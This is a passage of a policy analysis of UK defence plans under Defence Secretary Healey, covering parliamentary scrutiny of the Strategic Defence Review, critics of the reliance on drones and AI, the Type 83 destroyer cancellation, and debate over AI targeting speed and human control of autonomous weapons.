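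The evidence of harm is also thin. Scrogham did not name any companies or say how many jobs had been lost. Savill wrote that complaints from industry, especially from smaller firms, had "grown ever louder", but he gave no numbers. The delay probably hurt firms without the cash to wait, but neither Scrogham nor Savill showed how badly it hurt drone and AI companies in particular. When the plan appeared, the technology trade body techUK (2026) welcomed "genuine progress" and approved of its focus on AI and autonomy.

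### Healey and the committee

Several MPs also thought that Healey made it harder for Parliament to follow what he was doing. Allison reported that the Conservative Jesse Norman clashed with him at a Defence Committee hearing after the SDR came out. Norman said that the MOD's responsiveness to Parliament had "significantly fallen" and that Healey had given 21 media interviews about the review before informing MPs. Healey had written in a letter of 11 July that problems with a reading room caused a two-hour delay in showing MPs the document. Norman said there was no reading room. Healey denied that the letter was inaccurate, but conceded that the department had lacked a proper procedure for giving people access and said he had since created one.

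Norman returned to the subject in January 2026, when he asked for the documents the MOD produces in its annual budget cycle. Jeremy Pocklington, the department's top official, said the MOD was replacing that cycle with a longer-term one. Norman objected that without a record of the new system's starting point, the committee could not measure progress later. Healey promised to share a new benchmark.

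Healey was less accommodating when Derek Twigg, a Labour MP, asked why the MOD would not publish an annual report on carrying out the SDR. He said the review set the direction for the whole department, so he could not report on it separately from the department's other work. This is a weak reason, because it would not be hard to list the 62 recommendations each year and say what had happened to each.

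Twigg then asked whether the MOD had met every SDR commitment due by the end of 2025. "We have largely done that," Healey said. Twigg pressed him on "largely", and Healey admitted that work on military training was "off the pace". General Dame Sharon Nesmith, the deputy head of the armed forces, said the MOD had not delivered two of the commitments. She said part of the trouble with training had been "defining what the question was". Healey offered the committee a six-month audit. "Largely" was the department's own assessment, though it may well be right. If, as Savill argued, most of the dated targets were for institutions and processes, meeting them would be little evidence of progress on drones or AI.

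Healey gave the same kind of evidence for his MOD reforms, which he said were meant to get technology and equipment to troops faster. He told the Liberal Democrat Mike Martin that the department now had four budget holders instead of ten, a National Armaments Director, and one programme for weapons instead of 27. When Martin asked for specific examples of what had changed, Nesmith mentioned a new headquarters, a military intelligence service and a cyber force, but no equipment that had reached troops sooner. The reforms were about 18 months old and Healey expected them to last the whole Parliament, so it was early to look for results.

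Some evidence of faster delivery came later in the year. In the DIP, ministers wrote that the Navy was already fielding uncrewed equipment, including fast autonomous boats, for the mission in the Strait of Hormuz, with £120 million of spending in the current financial year. This shows that the MOD can move quickly in an urgent operation, but it does not test the normal procurement system.

Ajax, an armoured vehicle programme that Healey had inherited, gave MPs good reason to want outside checks on the SDR as well as his word, because he had not been able to rely on what his department told him about the vehicle. Healey told the committee that ministers "did not have the full facts" before decisions about whether Ajax was ready for initial use, and that he was furious that people had withheld vital information. The MOD withdrew the declaration that Ajax was ready and took the programme away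 from the Army.

After Healey left, the government conceded part of this. The DIP requires the MOD to send Parliament an annual update on delivery and on changes to its spending plans. The first is due by July 2027, two years after the SDR, and will track progress against the DIP rather than the SDR's 62 recommendations.

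## The case that it relied too much on drones and AI, or left out needed safeguards

Some defence analysts thought ministers were relying on drones to do the work of ships, armoured vehicles and soldiers. Campaigners and scholars of military ethics worried that faster targeting would leave people too little time to judge whom to attack.

### The case for drones

In July 2026 the land warfare commentator Nicholas Drummond made one of the harshest attacks on the DIP in *From a Vision to a Pathway*, but he accepted much of what the reviewers had said about Ukraine. No man's land, once 500 to 1,000 metres deep, is now a corridor of 30 to 40 kilometres in Ukraine, where drones find and attack anything that moves. They do much of the surveillance and striking that once needed crewed aircraft, often better and more cheaply, and without risking a crew. Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics at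 the University of Portsmouth, cited a naval example, the Russian patrol ship Sergey Kotov, which Ukrainian uncrewed boats destroyed.

The price of crewed platforms strengthens the case. The Royal Navy has only six Type 45 air defence destroyers, so it would lose a sixth of the class if one were sunk. The UK government said in the DIP that it had inherited a plan for small numbers of large crewed ships that was "both unaffordable and not what the modern threat demands".

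Neither Healey nor the reviewers proposed relying on drones alone, and his plan for the Army kept its tanks and artillery. RUSI judged in June 2025 that the reviewers treated drones as a vital capability "but not a panacea". It said it was fair to ask whether they had drawn too heavily on one war, but added that analysis from elsewhere supported the underlying ideas.

### Drones and conventional mass

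Drummond argues that drones can stop an enemy from using a stretch of land, but only soldiers can seize and occupy it. Neither army holds the corridor in Ukraine, for example. To take ground, soldiers need armoured vehicles that can survive the journey, air defence overhead, and artillery that works in any weather and despite jamming. Drones strengthen a force that already has these things, so in Drummond's view an army that gives them up to buy drones becomes weaker.

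Drummond accepted that drones cause around 80% of Russian casualties, but put this down mostly to Ukraine's shortage of artillery shells. If he is right, Healey's point that drones now kill more people than artillery is true of that war but is no reason for a well-supplied army to prefer drones. He added that both sides in Ukraine have had years to build their defences. A war elsewhere in Europe would probably begin with thinner defences and more movement.

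Most of this is persuasive, but the claim that ministers starved the conventional Army to pay for drones is weak. The four Army drone and robotics items that Drummond priced total £1.08 billion over four years, less than half the combined £1.5 billion he listed for ground-based air defence and £1 billion for new howitzers. He thought both of those sums far too small, and complained that ministers had put off replacing the Warrior infantry fighting vehicle. But his case is more for a bigger Army budget than against drones. He also wanted many more drones, including 50,000 for strikes, and factories able to make 500,000 a year in wartime. His programme would cost an extra £18–20 billion, at about £2 billion a year.

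Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, had made a similar objection to the SDR itself a year earlier. In *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare*, King (2025) wrote that the reviewers had greatly exaggerated what AI and autonomy could do and had ignored the need for large numbers of troops. Ukraine had about 300,000 soldiers at the front and Russia about 400,000. Britain had 136,000 regulars across all three services and would keep roughly that number, with 20% more active reserves. He argued that even swarms of autonomous drones would need people to program and operate them.

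King's point about numbers is hard to answer, although NATO plans assume that Britain would fight alongside its allies. His prediction that true autonomy would stay rare in combat looks weaker. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, by May 2026 Ukraine was using the Saker Scout, a drone that can use computer vision to find and strike infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment.

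### The Type 83 decision

For Drummond, the "clearest proof" that ministers had mistaken drones for mass was at sea. On 29 June 2026, the day before the DIP came out, the MOD cancelled the Type 83 destroyer, the planned successor to the Type 45. The Navy will instead get at least six Common Combat Vessels, according to the UK government's *At least six new air defence warships to defend UK waters*. These crewed ships will control two types of uncrewed ship, the missile-carrying Type 91 and the sensor-carrying Type 94. Ministers argued that spreading weapons and radars across many ships would make the fleet harder to disable than a few large ships, and would extend its reach without a matching rise in crew or cost.

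Lee set out what the Navy would lose. Early reports described a ship of 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes with 72 to 128 vertical launch cells, the tubes that hold its missiles. It would have protected aircraft carriers against drones, cruise and ballistic missiles, and hypersonic weapons. Lee concluded that drones could not replace its large magazine, its command facilities or its defence of a carrier group. Aerial and surface drones also need a ship to operate from, so they cannot replace large ships entirely.

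The comparison is less clear than Lee and Drummond suggest, because nobody has built or even designed either option. *UK's Type 83 destroyer stays in the shadows* (Naval Today, 2026) reported that in February 2026, when Healey was still in office, the MOD had not approved an outline business case for the Type 83 (it was tentatively due in June). Naval Technology called the Common Combat Vessel "entirely conceptual". The Type 91s are meant to supply the missiles that the crewed ship lacks. Whether they can depends on how many missiles each will carry, how many vessels the Navy buys, and whether the links between them survive jamming. Drummond warns that a competent enemy will keep breaking the Army's networks, and the same applies here. A destroyer with its own radar and missiles can keep fighting when its links fail, but an uncrewed missile ship may not.

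The timetable is a stronger reason for concern. Ministers expect the new vessels from the early 2030s, and the Type 45s will start to retire in 2035. But the DIP also says NATO believes Russia could be ready to use force against the alliance by the end of this decade. If war came then, the Navy would fight it with upgraded Type 45s. It would have done so under the old plan too, because the Type 83 was not due until about 2035.

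In *Matthew Savill Reacts to the Defence Investment Plan*, Savill called the DIP "a bold bet on technological solutions with no margin for error" unless the MOD bought and fielded the equipment quickly. He wrote that ministers were using autonomy to make up for the forces' limited mass, which put pressure on experimental technology and changing ideas. His concern is consistent with the MOD's record on deadlines. Lee's criticism, like Drummond's, was partly that Britain had too few drones. Britain aimed to produce up to 150,000 for Ukraine by the end of 2026, while Ukraine expected to make more than seven million that year.

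### How much of the bet was Healey's

Drummond, Lee and Savill all wrote about a plan that appeared after Healey left. The UK Defence Journal confirms that the Type 83 decision also came after his resignation. But the idea of a hybrid Navy behind that decision came from the SDR he had accepted, and his MOD was already assessing the Type 83 against its Hybrid Navy Strategy in February.

Healey had promised "cutting-edge warships" alongside autonomous vessels, and that promise did not require him to cancel the destroyer, though he might have done so anyway because money was short. Critics can fairly hold him responsible for the direction, but Jarvis and the government that approved the plan are responsible for the cancellation.

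### Drone Wars UK and the "dangerous consensus"

Drone Wars UK published *The Strategic Defence Review and Drone Warfare* while officials were still settling the SDR's final details. The group objected that the main parties, officials and defence commentators all favoured much more spending on drones and military AI without looking closely at the reasons.

Its central claim is that drones make war more likely. A government that can attack without risking its own soldiers faces less resistance at home, so it may use force sooner. Just over a decade earlier, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Many states and armed groups now use them, causing many civilian casualties. The group expected any new technology Britain funded to spread the same way.

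Drone Wars UK also doubted the lessons drawn from Ukraine. Large drones such as the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, once a symbol of Ukrainian resistance, had almost disappeared from the battlefield because they were easy to shoot down. Jamming brought down thousands of smaller ones. The group accepted that drones killed very large numbers of people, but saw no clear sign that they were changing the war's outcome. It wanted Britain to lead efforts to agree international controls.

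The claim about the threshold for war is plausible, and POST notes that a 2025 UN report raised a similar concern about AI. But Drone Wars UK gave no evidence that separates the effect of drones from the other reasons governments go to war. Its argument also fits remote strikes on weak opponents better than the war with Russia that the reviewers were planning for, in which British troops and cities would be at risk from the start. Restraint by Britain alone would probably make little difference to the spread of the technology, since Ukraine and Russia are already developing it quickly. That is one reason to seek rules that other countries also accept.

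Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, made a more specific objection to the SDR in June 2025. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, but in *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, Schwarz argued that the targeting web could leave soldiers minutes or even seconds to do so. She cited a report that Maven, an American targeting system that NATO has bought, could let a small team make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. She also feared a "flash war", in which a faulty sensor reading leads commanders to retaliate before anyone has checked it.

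The Army's early trials gave some support to the concern about speed. After the ASGARD trial in Estonia, the head of the Army said the system had cut the process from hours or days to seconds or minutes, as quoted in Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025). A person still approved the attacks, but the group also cited a press report that ASGARD could technically run without human oversight and that insiders did not rule this out if legal and ethical considerations changed.

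### RUSI on speed and legal checks

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), the most detailed study of these problems, came from within the defence sector. It drew on conversations and interviews with officials, service members, experts and industry figures, and on slides from an MOD event for companies in March 2026. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, which funded the work, all sell technology to armed forces and could gain from a larger targeting programme. However, RUSI says it kept its independence, and the paper's criticisms do not read as promotional.

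The targeting web's core team had listed on the slides the principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it." Tollast and colleagues replied that the team had misunderstood what safeguards are for. They argued that a legal review or technical check adds a step, and that although automation may shorten that step, the process would still be quicker without it. They compared the principle to expecting friction to speed up a moving object.

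The team may only have meant that software should do the checks faster than staff do now, which is possible and would often be useful. A program could compare a target with a list of protected sites in moments. But the wording is still a bad guide, because a good check sometimes has to delay or stop an attack. Staff who believed that every check must increase speed would have a reason to weaken any that didn't.

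Another principle on the slides was "automation by default, human by exception". This appears to conflict with the requirement for humans "in the loop" in the MOD's challenge book for industry. The two are compatible if automation covers tasks such as sorting images and people still approve strikes. Tollast and colleagues found that practitioners often had no shared understanding of how their roles would change. Some interviewees doubted the need for such rigorous safeguards, since Britain's enemies would not observe them.

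The same researchers also argued that ministers would have to give up some control. In counter-terrorism campaigns, ministers and senior officials could follow sensitive operations closely because staff planned them over weeks. A war with Russia could involve hundreds of strikes a day. The headquarters of a single Russian army would present 40 to 45 possible targets, not counting its guns, radars or 170 drone crews. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the United States by some reports carried out nearly 900 strikes in 12 hours.

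At that pace, mid-level and even junior commanders would have to authorise most strikes. Some of these strikes would kill civilians or provoke the enemy to escalate, and ministers would answer politically for decisions they had not made. One MOD official told the researchers that people now judge the damage "instantaneous[ly] on social media", which makes ministers less willing to take such risks. Tollast and colleagues wanted ministers to accept more delegation, or at least to set more precise limits beforehand.

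Delegation is consistent with their defence of safeguards, because it moves the decision to a different person without removing the checks. It makes the limits set in advance more important, because a junior officer with little time will have to rely on them. The researchers also warned against assuming that more strikes would bring victory. The bombing of Iran killed over 2,000 civilians, and they did not yet consider it a strategic success.

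### Human control of weapons

Britain's policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2022, when the Conservatives were in government. The MOD says there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. How much involvement is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. A person might approve each shot, or might set the area, the time and the type of target and let the weapon select and attack targets within those limits. The government said that year that a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, for example, may have to open fire faster than a human could react, as quoted in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022).

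The example shows why requiring a person to approve every shot could lead to deaths. But the policy is so flexible that it is hard to say what would breach it. In 2024 the government told the UN that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It defined these as weapons without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. By that definition, a weapon that picks its own targets need not count as fully autonomous if the MOD considers the human involvement appropriate.

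A House of Lords committee had asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The MOD resisted, saying that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and could hinder international talks (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Cartlidge, speaking from opposition, sided with the MOD in the Commons debate of 13 January 2025. He urged the Defence Committee not to ignore ethics, because he wanted Britain to keep "maximum freedom of operation" and avoid new definitions of autonomy that might limit its forces (Hansard, 2025). Lewell later told another MP that progress on military AI should come with a strong ethical framework and a human in the loop.

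Healey's junior ministers gave most of the replies on this subject. When an MP asked on 30 June 2025 what specific measures the government was taking to prevent harm from autonomous weapons, Luke Pollard said Britain would always comply with humanitarian law and was taking part in talks at the UN and elsewhere, but he named no new safeguard (Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems*).

Al Carns went further in May 2026, while he was still Healey's armed forces minister. He told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one. He said this was consistent with existing policy, and it probably was, which shows how much the policy allows. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no specific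 British commitment explicitly banned the step, but that it could put serious pressure on the rules about responsibility and civilian protection. The government had begun reviewing its regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February.

Healey answered the objection about mass by agreeing with Mike Martin that Britain needed a large force with good enough technology, and the MOD explained why it dropped the Type 83. But neither appears to have directly answered Drone Wars UK's claim that drones make war more likely, Schwarz's warning about the time left for judgement, or RUSI's criticism of the tempo principle. Promising to obey the law does not answer Schwarz, who asked whether soldiers would have time to apply it.

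In the DIP, ministers promised to set out "clear policy frameworks" for dependable AI and its responsible use, after they had allocated the money for the targeting web. In October 2026 a Conservative MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. In its answer, printed in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the Foreign Office listed UN discussions, work with NATO and an international process on responsible use. It did not mention a binding treaty, which Drone Wars UK said Britain had opposed the year before. In November *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticised the MOD for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, it will be difficult to tell whether AI has made British strikes more or less dangerous for civilians.
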